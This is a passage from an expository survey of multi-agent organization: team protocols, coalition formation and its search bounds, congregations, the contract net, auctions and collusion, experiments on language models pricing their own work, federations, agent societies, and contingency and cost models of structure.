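STEAM also offers evidence on how far teamwork depends on the domain. The transport mission reused all 283 rules from the attack mission and added none for coordination. Both missions involved helicopters in the same military simulator, so this is a fairly easy test. In simulated soccer, the players used 110 of the rules, about 38 percent. Tambe attributes the lower figure to the players' poor spatial reasoning, which often kept them from recognizing that a teammate had failed, for example when a pass went wrong. If so, the soccer players need the same principles of teamwork as the helicopters but have trouble perceiving when to apply them.

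### A test with and without the duty to inform

Nick Jennings reached a similar design from an industrial application, the monitoring of an electricity network in northern Spain. In his first system, agents lost coordination whenever something unexpected happened. *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (Jennings, 1992) describes how some agents kept working on a goal that another agent knew to be obsolete, while others waited for the results of tasks that other agents had abandoned.

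His remedy, joint responsibility, extends the commitment from the goal to the agreed plan. Suppose three agents are diagnosing a fault. One reads alarm messages from the network, one works out which area has lost power, and one identifies the broken equipment, checking its suspects against the blackout area. If the blackout area arrives late, the goal is still worth pursuing but the plan no longer works as agreed. The agent that notices this must tell the others and, if it can, propose a solution such as a new schedule.

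*Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments* (Jennings and Mamdani, 1999) compared three versions of this group. In the responsible version, agents formed joint intentions and told one another when these collapsed. In the selfish version, they formed the same intentions, but an agent that noticed a problem simply stopped its own work. In the implicit version, agents had no joint intentions but passed on information they expected to interest others. Jennings and Mamdani varied the probability that a joint action would become unsustainable and measured wasted effort, the number of processing cycles between the cause of the failure and the moment an agent stopped working, averaged over the three agents and 100 runs.

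The responsible group wasted significantly less effort than the other two, and the selfish group wasted the most. Unlike the implicit agents, the selfish agents had agreed on a common plan, so a joint plan without the duty to inform led to more wasted effort than no joint plan. In the selfish group, an agent that couldn't detect the problem itself completed all its useless work.

The measure starts counting only when something has gone wrong, so it leaves out the overhead of setting up the team, which Jennings and Mamdani measured separately. The responsible group always started later than the implicit one because it negotiated its membership and plan each time. Its start and finish times also rose more steeply than the implicit group's as message delays increased. The extra processing was rarely a problem, and the gap in start times stayed nearly constant unless the agents had very little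 computing power. Jennings and Mamdani suggest a leaner protocol for simple interactions or urgent tasks.

Teams therefore suit work in which one agent's discoveries change what others should do often enough to justify the effort of forming a team. They are not worth forming when the parts of the work are independent, when events rarely upset the plan, or when messages arrive too late to be useful. Size can also cause problems unrelated to communication overhead. According to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026), researchers at NTT Research and Harvard found that groups of AI agents above a certain size may split into camps over the same evidence.

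### What a coalition is worth

Team members accept a personal loss if the team gains by it. Agents that represent different companies usually won't, so they need to know what each possible group would earn.

Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (1998), divide coalition formation into three activities. The agents split into groups, each group works out the best way to pool its tasks and resources, and the members share the proceeds. In their model, the value of each possible group is the money it earns minus the cost of the resources it uses. A partition places each agent in exactly one group, and its value is the sum of the values of its groups.

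If merging two groups never reduces their combined value, the best partition is the grand coalition, which includes everyone. In practice merging can reduce value, even though the merged group could in principle go on doing exactly what its two parts did before. More members have to communicate, the joint planning problem is harder to solve, and competition authorities may impose penalties. With limited time, a large group may not finish its planning.

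Suppose four delivery companies, each represented by an agent, can share trucks. Every company that joins a group saves the group one truck, worth 10 a day, so a group of s companies saves 10(s − 1). Each pair of members also has to align its schedules, which costs c a day. The group's value is then

10(s − 1) − c·s(s − 1)/2.

Four companies have 15 possible partitions, which fall into five types.

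| Partition | Number of this type | Value with c = 1 | Value with c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 1 | 24 | 12 |
| Three together, one alone | 4 | 17 | 11 |
| Two pairs | 3 | 18 | 14 |
| One pair, two alone | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| All alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The grand coalition is best when the coordination cost c is below 2.5, two pairs are best when it is between 2.5 and 10, and above 10 the companies should stay apart. The grand coalition has six pairs to coordinate and the two-pair structure has two, so the grand coalition's costs grow three times as fast with c. As with the span of control, a cost that one could measure in advance determines which structure is best.

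### Searching the partitions

In the delivery example, every group of the same size has the same value, so one can compare the five types by hand. Real companies differ in their routes and trucks, so each group may need its own calculation. The number of partitions then becomes a problem, since ten agents have 115,975 of them, and Sandholm and colleagues put the practical limit for checking all partitions at about 15 agents.

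They asked how good a partition one can guarantee finding after checking only some of the partitions. They arranged the partitions in levels by number of groups. With four agents, the bottom level contains the grand coalition of all four. The next level contains the seven partitions into two groups, of which four split off a single agent and three form two pairs. The third level contains the six partitions into three groups, and the top level contains the one in which every agent is alone.

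If no group has a negative value, searching the two lowest levels, 8 of the 15 partitions, guarantees a result worth at least a quarter of the best. The lowest level is the grand coalition, and the second pairs every other group with the agents it leaves out, so the search covers every possible group. The best partition found is therefore worth at least as much as the most valuable single group. No partition contains more than four groups, so none can be worth more than four times the best one found.

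The best partition can be worth four times as much as the best one found in the search. Suppose each of the four agents earns 1 alone and every larger group earns nothing. The best partition leaves all four agents alone and is worth 4, but each of the eight partitions searched has at most one agent alone, so the best of them is worth 1.

Checking a ninth partition, the one at the top, improves the guarantee to a factor of two. Each partition still unchecked consists of a pair and two single agents. The pair appears in one partition already checked, and the two single agents both appear on their own in another. The unchecked partition is worth the sum of those two parts, so it is worth at most twice as much as the best partition found.

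With *a* agents, the two lowest levels contain 2^(*a*−1) partitions, and searching them all guarantees a result within a factor of *a* of the best. Sandholm and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee anything by searching fewer, because it would miss at least one group, and that group could be worth any amount. Searching one more partition halves the factor. For ten agents, 512 partitions guarantee a factor of ten and 513 a factor of five. After that, the guarantee improves slowly, and it takes two more levels to reach a factor of about a third of *a*.

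This is less than half a percent of all the partitions of ten agents, and the share shrinks towards zero as agents join. But the number to check doubles with each new agent, reaching 524,288 for twenty. The guarantee also gets weaker. With a factor of ten, the search may return a partition worth 10 when another is worth 100. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) credits Sandholm and colleagues with the first method of this kind that can stop at any time and still bound its error, and describes later work that searches the remaining partitions in a different order.

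The model assumes that a group's value doesn't depend on what outsiders do. Sandholm and colleagues point out that shared resources can break this assumption. If two pairs of delivery companies need the same loading dock at 6 a.m., each pair is worth less when the other exists, so adding up what each would be worth alone overstates the total.

### Self-interest in coalitions

Agents can divide the search for the best partition among themselves, but a self-interested agent may skip its share or report the partition that suits it best. Sandholm and colleagues propose random checks, in which one agent searches another's share again and collects a fine from that agent if it finds a better partition than the one reported. A high enough fine makes honest searching almost certain and checks rare.

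Sharing the proceeds can be harder than finding the partition. Suppose any two of three companies can save 12 by cooperating, and including the third saves nothing more. If A and B agree on 6 each, C can offer B 7 and keep 5. A, now left with nothing, can then offer C 6. Some pair can always do better by making a new deal, so no agreement is stable. Members of a team don't have this problem, because they care only about the total.

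Designers usually avoid the full search. Some limit the size of groups. Twenty agents can form 1,048,575 groups, but only 1,350 with three members or fewer. Sandholm and colleagues warn that the best partition under such a limit may be far worse than the best one overall. Another approach is to let each agent decide for itself. Horling and Lesser describe a system by Lerman and Shehory in which buying agents joined and left group purchase orders in search of low prices. The system needed little communication or computation and reached an equilibrium, but it did not guarantee the value of the groups or how fast they would form.

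Coalitions suit agents with different owners or interests, tasks that no member can do as efficiently alone, and groups small enough to evaluate. They stop being worthwhile when the effort of coordinating another member outweighs what that member contributes, or when finding a coalition takes longer than the opportunity lasts. Agents that form a coalition for a single purpose also have to search again for the next one.

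### Congregations

Agents that need partners repeatedly can avoid much of this search by joining a congregation, a lasting group of likely partners. Horling and Lesser compare congregations to clubs and academic departments. Members come and go, and each pursues its own long-term benefit. Brooks and Durfee, in *Congregation Formation in Multiagent Systems*, explain that an agent's search then grows with the size of its congregation, not the whole population. In a population of 10,000, a member of a congregation of 20 has 19 candidates to consider.

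The disadvantage of congregations is that an agent's best partner may belong to another one. *Congregating and Market Formation* (Brooks and Durfee, 2002) measured this tradeoff in a simulated economy of 50 sellers and 50 buyers of articles in ten categories, such as sports or arts. Each buyer had a favorite category and valued an article in it at between 5 and 10. An article's value to the buyer fell steadily the further its category was from the favorite. Buyers and sellers each chose one marketplace, where a simple auction matched them. Every message or comparison in the auction cost 0.1, which the agents in that marketplace shared equally.

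After each round, an agent that had received less than half the value it sought moved to another marketplace at random, while the others stayed. Groups could form without anyone assigning members, because an agent that stays put is easier for others to find. The experimenters tested nine marketplace counts between 1 and 500, with ten runs of 1,000 rounds each.

With one marketplace, the auction found the best possible matches, but it cost so much that the sellers lost money overall. Their profit after costs rose steeply as the number of marketplaces grew, peaked at 25 and then declined. With 250 or 500 marketplaces, agents spent many early rounds in marketplaces without a suitable partner.

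A rough calculation shows why the peak lies in between. If an auction compares every buyer with every seller, one marketplace needs 50 × 50 = 2,500 comparisons, which cost 250 in total. With m equal marketplaces, the total cost falls to 250/m, which is 25 with 10 marketplaces, 10 with 25 marketplaces and 5 with 50 marketplaces. Going from 25 to 50 marketplaces saves only 5 more, but leaves each with an average of one buyer and one seller, who may want different things.

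The location of the peak is less certain than its existence. The nearest settings to it that Brooks and Durfee tried were 10 and 50, so the best number could lie anywhere between them. They also note that the best number depends on costs. If articles are worth much more than the computation, accurate matching matters more, and if comparisons cost nothing, a single marketplace is best. The profit figures cover only the sellers, so they don't show which number was best for the buyers.

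In a second experiment, Brooks and Durfee varied the size of the economy from 10 to 500 buyers, with an equal number of sellers and one marketplace for every two sellers. Profit per seller stayed roughly constant, which supports the claim that congregations let a system grow. However, they carried over this ratio of marketplaces to sellers from the first experiment and didn't test whether it was still the best for other sizes.

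In the experiments, agents with low standards settled faster than agents that wanted the full value, but in worse groups. When buyers accepted fewer categories, good groups were harder to find, though the agents still obtained a large share of the possible profit.

Congregations suit large populations of agents that need partners repeatedly and whose interests are stable enough for past partners to be a good guide to future ones. They stop helping when the groups are too small to contain a good match, or when agents change groups so often that they search as much as they would without congregations. Congregations can also make coalition formation practical by reducing the number of possible groups. A hundred agents can form about 10^30 different groups, but a congregation of ten can form only 1,023. However, this excludes every coalition whose members belong to different congregations.

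## Markets, federations and societies

A congregation shortens the list of possible partners, but an agent with work to hand out still has to choose one. In a market, the candidates make offers and the best offer wins. The choice can then use what each candidate knows about itself, such as how busy it is, without anyone having to collect that information in advance.

### The contract net

An early scheme of this kind is the contract net, a set of rules for computers that solve a problem together. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) distinguishes a manager, which hands out a task, from a contractor, which carries it out. These roles last only as long as the contract, and an agent can manage one task while working as a contractor on another.

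Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some of its computers, or nodes, have plenty of processing power but no sensors, while others have sensors but can process little. A processing node finds suppliers of sensor data through four kinds of message:

- Announcement: Node 25 broadcasts the type of task and its own position. It adds a rule about who may bid (only nodes with sensors in area A), a list of the information it wants in a bid, and a deadline.
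- Bid: Each sensor node ranks the announcements it has received by distance, because a nearby manager is easier to reach. Just before the nearest manager's deadline, it sends that manager a bid. Node 42 states its position and lists its three sensors.
- Award: Node 25 compares the bids and picks a set of nodes that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. Its award to node 42 names the two sensors it wants node 42 to use.
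- Report: Node 42 does the work and sends back the results, all at once or in installments.

Managers and contractors choose each other and can use different criteria. The sensor nodes select a nearby manager, while the managers select nodes that provide good coverage. A contractor may also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too. This creates a hierarchy that lasts until the work is done. If a contractor fails, its manager can announce the task again, and a new node can join by listening for announcements and bidding.

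When an announcement brings no bids, the manager can ask every node for an immediate answer. If all are busy, the manager waits and tries again. If none is eligible, it can relax the eligibility conditions. When most nodes are busy, idle nodes can instead announce that they are free. A manager that already knows the right node can award it the task without negotiation. This resembles an order in a hierarchy, except that the node may refuse.

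Each negotiation takes time and messages, so Smith recommends the protocol for problems that split into fairly large and independent subtasks.

### Why contracts are short-sighted

The contract net awards tasks one at a time, and each manager compares only the bids for its own task. Suppose the transport ministry's agents have two jobs to hand out. Summarizing a press release would cost the statistics agent 4 and the news agent 5, so the statistics agent wins that job. A minute later, another manager announces a second job, reconciling two ways of measuring journey times. The statistics agent could do it for 6, but it is busy, and in Smith's protocol only idle agents bid. The next cheapest is the calculating agent, at 20. The two jobs cost 24 in total, but would have cost 11 if the news agent had taken the first. The first manager chose the lower bid and had no way of knowing about the second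 job.

Smith describes a related problem. Bids are binding and a node may have several outstanding, so it can win several contracts at about the same time. It handles them in the order they arrived, so an urgent task may wait behind a trivial one. Letting urgent tasks interrupt others would help, but the agents would need a shared way to express urgency. Letting nodes refuse awards would add at least one message per contract, and limiting each node to one bid at a time would leave nodes idle while they wait for an answer.

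Schillo, Fischer and Kray (2001) named this difficulty in *The Eager Bidder Problem*. An agent that reserves time for every task it bids on may turn away other work and then lose the bid. If it instead reserves time only after winning, it may promise more than it can do, as Schillo, Fischer and Knabe (2001) point out in *The Contract-Net with Confirmation Protokoll*.

In Sandholm (1993), five dispatch centers in Finland, three belonging to one delivery company and two to another, traded deliveries by contract. Each center bid its marginal cost, the amount a delivery would add to the cost of its existing routes. The trades lowered total transport costs because a truck that already visits a town can carry another parcel there for almost nothing.

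When centers could have several bids pending at once, they sometimes won deliveries that had become unprofitable because other contracts had since changed their routes. When each could have only one announcement and one bid pending, every center's costs fell steadily, but reaching the same savings took more rounds. Centers did not look ahead to future contracts in either version.

### Auctions and honest bids

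Agents that belong to one system have little reason to exaggerate their costs. Competing companies do have a reason, but auction rules can remove it.

Suppose three agents could do a task at costs of 5, 7 and 9. If the winner received its own bid, the cheapest agent would want to bid just under 7, but it would have to guess the others' bids. In a Vickrey auction, the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. (When agents are buying something, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.) If all three bid their true costs, the first agent wins, receives 7 and earns 2.

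None of the three can do better by misreporting its cost. If the first agent bids anything else below 7, it still wins and receives 7. If it bids above 7, it loses the task and its profit. The second agent can win only by bidding below 5, and would then receive 5 for work that costs it 7. The third would lose 4 in the same way. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives for winning. Bidding its true cost is therefore best, because it then wins exactly when the price is above that cost.

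Prices can even correct the short-sightedness of contracts if agents can look ahead. In the ministry's example, the statistics agent would be paid 20 for the second job and make a profit of 14. If it thinks this job will come up with probability q, taking the first job costs it 4 plus an expected loss of 14q, so it should bid 4 + 14q. This exceeds the news agent's bid of 5 when q is above 1/14, or about 7 percent. The news agent would then get the press release, although nobody had planned the two jobs together. But the statistics agent has to estimate both q and the later price when it bids.

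The case for truthful bids also depends on the bidders acting separately. If the agent with a cost of 7 agrees to stay out, the agent with a cost of 5 receives 9, and the two can share the extra 2 at the buyer's expense. Horling and Lesser describe a similar weakness in Kasbah, an electronic marketplace where buyers' agents raised their offers over time until one met the seller's price. Buyers who agreed to raise their offers more slowly could push the price down. A seller who learned the buyers' limits could wait for the highest one.

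Another difficulty arises when tasks belong together, as two deliveries to the same town do. In a combinatorial auction, agents may bid on bundles of tasks, and the auctioneer has to find the cheapest set of bids that covers every task once. Suppose the bids for three deliveries are as follows:

- 9 for the first and second together
- 12 for the third
- 8 for the first
- 10 for the second and third together

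The bid of 9 is the cheapest per delivery, but accepting it leaves only the bid of 12 for the third delivery, for a total of 21. The other two bids cover all three deliveries for 18.

The number of possible bundles roughly doubles with each added delivery, as the number of possible coalitions does with each added agent, and any bundle may attract bids. Finding the best combination is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Horling and Lesser note that some methods still perform well in practice. Sandholm's dispatch centers formed bundles by rules of thumb, such as combining deliveries to neighboring stops. This is faster but may miss the best trades.

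### Can language models price their own work?

A truthful bid is useful only if the bidder can estimate its own costs accurately. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They gave six models 93 software tasks, each a real bug report or request from an open-source project, with tests to check the solution. Before attempting each task, a model estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt and the number of tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) it would use.

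Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the estimates into bids. In their simulated auction, a model that solves the task receives a payment and a model that fails pays a penalty of $2. If the attempt costs c and the model expects to succeed with probability p, it breaks even with a payment of

(c + 2(1 − p)) / p.

Each model bid alone against a random price limit between $0 and $1. If its bid was below the limit, it won and was paid the limit, so it had no reason to bid anything but its break-even price. With c at 5 cents, that price is $1.25 for a model that puts its chances at 63 percent and 20 cents for one that puts them at 93 percent.

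| Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
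| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

The models were about equally good at the work but differed widely in how they rated their own abilities. GPT-5.2 asked for so much that it won one auction in 19, although it would have solved four tasks in five. The last column shows what each model would have earned if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Only the two Claude models forecast their results better than a forecast that gave every task the average success rate. The models' estimates of token use were worse. Gemini, for example, estimated about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

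A short summary of each model's past record raised the average stated chance from 72.7 to 80.6 percent, close to the actual 79.0 percent. But average profit did not improve, because the models still could not predict which tasks they would fail.

In a second experiment, the same six models competed for 50 of the tasks. The system scored their bids, gave each task to the highest scorer and, if that model failed, gave a different model one more attempt. This market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 alone, also with two attempts, solved 24. Fradkin and Krishnan then replaced the bidding with a central router, a single model that read the tasks and assigned the workers. The router solved 27 tasks, and a rerun of the market for comparison solved 23.

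Testing the two explanations for the many models of organization calls for this kind of comparison, in which the workers, tasks and limits stay the same and only the way of deciding changes. Whether the market beat the router depended on the run of the market, so the experiment shows no difference between the two structures. The environment mattered more than the structure. When GPT-5.2 could run tests and revise its work, it solved 37 of the 50 tasks alone. All six models now have successors, whose self-assessments may be more accurate.

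### Selling unfinished work

Markets can also connect the steps of a single piece of work. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), an agent buys an unfinished task, works on it and sells it to the next agent. Only the agent that completes the task receives the reward, and the others earn money from their sales.

They first tried this on simulated translations that could pass through several languages and paid $1 when completed. The cheapest route from French to Korean ran through Spanish and English, and its three steps cost 1, 1 and 2 cents. For a known order, the agent for the last step could therefore offer up to 98 cents for the English text, the agent before it up to 97 cents for the Spanish text, and the first agent up to 96 cents for the French original. An agent that translated directly from French to English had costs of 50 cents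 and could offer at most 48 cents for the original, so it would lose and the agents would find the cheapest route without anyone planning it.

This works only if buyers compete. With one agent per step, a buyer had no rivals and could get the text for almost nothing. The agents before it then earned too little to cover their costs and dropped out, which left other steps with a single buyer, until the chain collapsed. With several translators per step and slightly different costs, the cheap route returned. Two of the four methods agents used to learn bidding still did poorly with two competitors per step, but all the methods worked with four competitors.

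Gemp and colleagues next tested the market on research questions. Eight agents sold documents from four collections, with two agents for each collection, and a ninth wrote the answer. All used the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. After training, the market answered 73.4 percent of questions correctly. The same model, working as a single controller that alternated between reasoning and searching, answered 48.4 percent correctly. A single controller with the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 78.8 percent correctly.

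| System | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One controller, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 cents |
| Market, small model | 73.4% | 0.102 cents |
| One controller, large model | 78.8% | 1.060 cents |

The market therefore beat a single agent of the same kind, at three times the cost, and came fairly close to a much more expensive one. But when its agents learned to bid with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, the market answered only 40.0 percent of questions correctly. The two bidding methods differed by 33 points, more than the 25-point gap between the better market and the single small model.

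The results on other tasks were closer. On questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, the market scored 85.0 percent and the single small model 84.8 percent. In a test on competition mathematics that used a different model, agents bid on whether to check and improve a solution or submit it. They scored 74.8 percent, against 72.6 percent for a prompted controller that chose between the same options and used slightly fewer revisions.

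These markets were only partly decentralized. In the research task, a central model rated how relevant each agent was to the current state of the question, and the bidders based their offers on its ratings. A small trained network set each agent's bids because Gemp and colleagues, citing *MarketBench*, considered language models bad at estimating their own chances of success. Only one agent owns the task at a time, so agents cannot work in parallel. Gemp and colleagues did not test the design against collusion.

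### Correcting the bids

Another remedy for poor self-knowledge is to correct models' self-reports. In *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026), a planner breaks a question into parts, and each candidate model rates its confidence that it can do each part. The system adjusts the ratings using the models' past results on similar tasks, subtracts a penalty for cost and gives each part to the model with the highest score. This way of assigning work borrows the form of an auction, but no money changes hands.

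Zhou and colleagues tested Agora on five sets of questions, with two candidate models for each. The table compares Agora with the better single model (for the questions about scientific papers, the one better at strict reasoning) and with the same auction using uncorrected ratings.

| Test | Single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
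| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

With raw confidence, the auction did worse than the single model on four of the five tests, because overconfident models won work they could not do. With corrected confidence, it did better on all five, though by very different amounts. The gain on AIME was measured on only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On SciCode, the auction was about level with the single model and behind a simpler method (45.4 percent), which asked the weaker model first and called the stronger one if the weaker model's answers disagreed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the corrections did not transfer well because they came from competitive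 programming.

The largest gain came where the two candidates had different strengths. On SPIQA, Grok found the right part of the paper 85.4 percent of the time and Qwen 67.3 percent, but Qwen did better on strict reasoning. Agora gave 81 percent of the searching to Grok and about a third of the reasoning, mostly the harder cases, to Qwen. If one model is better at everything, bidding only adds overhead, so Zhou and colleagues recommend using that model alone. On MMLU-Pro, half of the gain over the single model came from breaking up the question, before any auction took place.

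An agent that can do a job itself also has to decide whether to use the market. In *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025), agents compared their own costs with the prices of outside contractors. Over 240 tasks with real language models, outsourcing cut costs by 20.3 percent when agents sometimes made random choices to try out contractors, but by only 1.9 percent when they did not, so the agents' own judgment of when to buy was of little use.

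### Federations

Participants in a market keep control of their own affairs. Members of a federation give some of that control to an intermediary, which deals with outsiders on their behalf. Horling and Lesser describe several kinds of intermediary, including these:

- A broker accepts requests, splits them if necessary and gives the parts to suitable members.
- A translator converts messages between agents that use different languages or vocabularies.
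- A monitor keeps track of what members are doing and informs those who need to know.

One agent may do all of this. It may also protect the group by refusing requests, in which case Horling and Lesser call it an embassy.

Federations are especially useful for connecting programs that weren't designed to work together. If the ministry has ten agents and a city has ten older programs with their own data formats, linking them directly could require 100 connections, one for each pair. With a translator on each side, 21 connections are enough, because each program connects only to its own translator and the two translators connect to each other.

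The intermediary easily becomes a bottleneck because everything passes through it. Suppose a broker needs half a second to handle a message, and each member makes one request every 30 seconds. If the broker passes on both the request and the reply, 30 members keep it fully busy, and with more members the queue keeps growing. In the manufacturing system MetaMorph, the intermediary instead introduced the two parties and then withdrew. A broker that did this in the example could serve 60 members, but the partners must be able to talk to each other directly, and the requester no longer has a single contact that hides changes in the group.

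### How many agents one intermediary should serve

The sensor network described earlier as a matrix organization also provides measurements of this bottleneck, because its track managers had to find their sensors through the sector managers. Sectors of 4 to 9 sensors best balanced total traffic against the load on individual managers.

Horling, Mailler and Lesser analyze the same system in *A Case Study of Organizational Effects in a Distributed Sensor Network* (2004). They explain that messages traveled less far when sectors were small because the job of tracking a target moved to a nearer agent as the target crossed sector boundaries. The heavy traffic to managers of large sectors did no harm in the experiment because the simulated clock had been slowed so that no agent was ever overloaded. They note that larger sectors would give better accuracy if the managers could handle the load.

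The pattern stayed the same when the number of targets varied from 1 to 24, though traffic became more even because more agents had work to do. When the number of sensors in a single sector varied from 9 to 81, the sector manager's message count rose steeply with network size, while track managers and ordinary sensors sent and received about as many messages as before. A larger network thus puts almost all of the additional load on this intermediary.

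Horling and colleagues also derived equations for each agent's load. One gives the average number of sector managers that a track manager has to keep informed. The track manager knows only that its target is somewhere within a circle of radius b, and it informs the manager of every sector that the circle touches. If each sector covers a square with side s, the average number is

(s² + 4bs + πb²) / s².

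When the radius is half the side of the square, this is about 3.8. It falls to 2.2 when the side doubles and approaches 1 in very large sectors. A faster target is harder to pin down, which increases b and has roughly the same effect as shrinking the sectors. Sector size should therefore depend partly on target speed, which a designer can know in advance. They compared the predictions of another equation, which estimates how many measurements the sensors deliver, with results for 2, 4 and 12 targets. They had first fitted its constants to this system, so the agreement supports the equation's form more than its ability to predict a new network.

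### Societies and their laws

A society is open to agents from different designers, with different goals and abilities, and it persists as they come and go. It coordinates them through norms, which are rules that all members should follow. An electronic marketplace is often a society, since any agent may trade there if it uses the right messages and currency and accepts the auction results.

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied such rules with robots that move around a grid to carry out tasks and must not enter the same square at the same time. A central planner would have to keep track of a great many possible encounters. If 30 robots negotiated with each other, 435 pairs might need to talk at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead worked out traffic laws in advance. According to Horling and Lesser, these laws restrict the robots' movements so that they never collide and always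 reach their destinations within a limited time.

A law of this type, cruder than theirs, shows how it can work. One closed loop runs through all 100 squares of a ten-by-ten grid, and every robot must move one square forward along it at each step. Because all robots move together, none enters an occupied square, and each can reach any destination within 99 steps without sending a message. But the shortest route between two squares is never more than 18 steps, and a robot going to the square just behind it must travel 99. A better law would allow shortcuts and still prevent collisions.

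The loop also fails if a single robot stops, because the one behind runs into it. Norms work only if members can and do follow them, and an open society can't rely on that. Some designs let agents observe one another and lower the reputation of those that break the rules, so the offenders lose business. Others have trusted institutions check whether agents have fulfilled their contracts. Before it enters, an agent may also have to negotiate a social contract that states the conditions of its membership.

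Strict laws can make goals unreachable, while loose ones prevent few conflicts. On the grid, for example, an agent forbidden to leave its row could not reach a goal in another row. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz recommend the smallest and simplest set of laws that meets the society's needs. Adding institutions has drawbacks too. Horling and Lesser point out that a society exists partly to make life simpler for its members, but that an agent needs to be fairly sophisticated to use the society's courts, directories and contracts. Where using them is compulsory, simpler agents may be unable to join.

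## Cost models that show why the best structure changes

A contract, a broker and a standing law can each determine which agent does which task, but they need different numbers of messages and fail in different ways. Researchers had earlier seen the same variety in how companies are organized. They developed a theory to explain it, and later a way to calculate which structure costs least.

### Contingency theory and the idea of fit

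Early management writers looked for principles that every organization should follow. Under Henri Fayol's "unity of command", for example, each person has one boss, a rule that Paperclip also applies to AI agents. In the 1960s, researchers found that successful companies differed in structure. Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker (1961) studied British firms, many of them in electronics, and distinguished two styles of management. A mechanistic firm has fixed duties and a clear chain of command. This works well while its markets and technology stay the same. In an organic firm, duties shift and people consult whoever has the relevant knowledge. This works better when conditions keep changing.

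Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch (1967) compared companies that made plastics, food and containers. Plastics had the least certain environment, and its successful firms had the most dissimilar departments and put the most effort into coordinating them. Jay Galbraith later explained such findings by arguing that the less an organization knows about a task beforehand, the more information it has to gather and share during the work. It can reduce this need by keeping spare resources or by giving each unit everything it requires to finish its own product. It can also process more information, through better reporting systems or direct contact between departments.

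Contingency theory grew out of this work. *Structural Contingency Theory* summarizes Lex Donaldson's 2001 version, in which an organization is effective when its structure fits the conditions it faces. An organization that grows or enters new markets loses that fit, performs worse, and eventually reorganizes. The theory therefore predicts that mechanistic firms do better in stable conditions and organic firms do better in changing ones, which is the kind of reversal the domain explanation requires.

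It is hard to tell whether a structure fits. If a researcher decides that a structure fits because the company using it succeeds, no evidence can count against the theory. Some studies show that firms in changing industries tend to have looser structures, and assume that the survivors fit without measuring performance. Other studies test whether a structure's effect on performance changes with the conditions, or compare each firm with an ideal profile of many features. Because "fit" has several meanings, a researcher can often find one that the data support.

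*Return on Assets Loss from Situational and Contingency Misfits* provides a fairer test because its rules were fixed before the results were examined. The paper turned a contingency model by Richard Burton and Børge Obel into if-then rules for identifying misfits and applied them to 224 small and medium-sized Danish firms. Firms with misfits had a lower return on assets than firms without any but, contrary to the researchers' expectation, additional misfits did not add to the loss. If each misfit did its own damage, the losses should have accumulated, so a common cause such as poor management may explain part of the result.

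*Does Organizational Structure Matter?* (Stein, 1996) compares a mechanistic organization to a tree network and an organic one to a fully connected group. Stein expected the group to cope better with noisy information and the tree to respond faster, and proposed simulations to test this. Stein also quotes the economist Roy Radner, who conceded in 1992 that economics alone could not yet explain when businesses should be hierarchies. Contingency theory identifies conditions that matter, but a calculation is needed to find how much a condition must change before another structure becomes better.

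### Four structures and three costs

Thomas Malone and Stephen Smith developed such a calculation in the 1980s. Malone published one version in 1987 as *Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*. The working paper behind it, *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure and Its Use in Predicting Effects* (Malone, 1986), gives the full assumptions.

Suppose the transport ministry now publishes ten regular reports and has ten statistics agents. Malone's four structures differ in how a report's tasks reach these agents:

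- In a product hierarchy (the multi-divisional form), each report has its own manager and statistics agent.
- In a functional hierarchy, all the statistics agents form one department. An executive office sends each task to the department's manager, who chooses an agent.
- In a centralized market, each report has an independent buyer. The buyers send their tasks to a broker, who keeps track of the agents and chooses one.
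- In a decentralized market, each buyer asks every statistics agent for a bid and picks the best, as in the contract net.

Malone compares organizational structures on three costs. Production cost is the cost of the agents' capacity plus the cost of delays. Coordination cost depends on the number of communication links and messages. Vulnerability cost is the expected loss when agents or managers fail.

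The four structures produce the same things from the same tasks. Tasks arrive at random, at the same average rate for every product, and take a random time to complete. Agents and managers fail independently at constant rates. When a statistics agent fails, another takes over its task if the structure lets them share work. Otherwise, the product stops until the agent recovers. When a manager fails, every product that depends on that manager stops.

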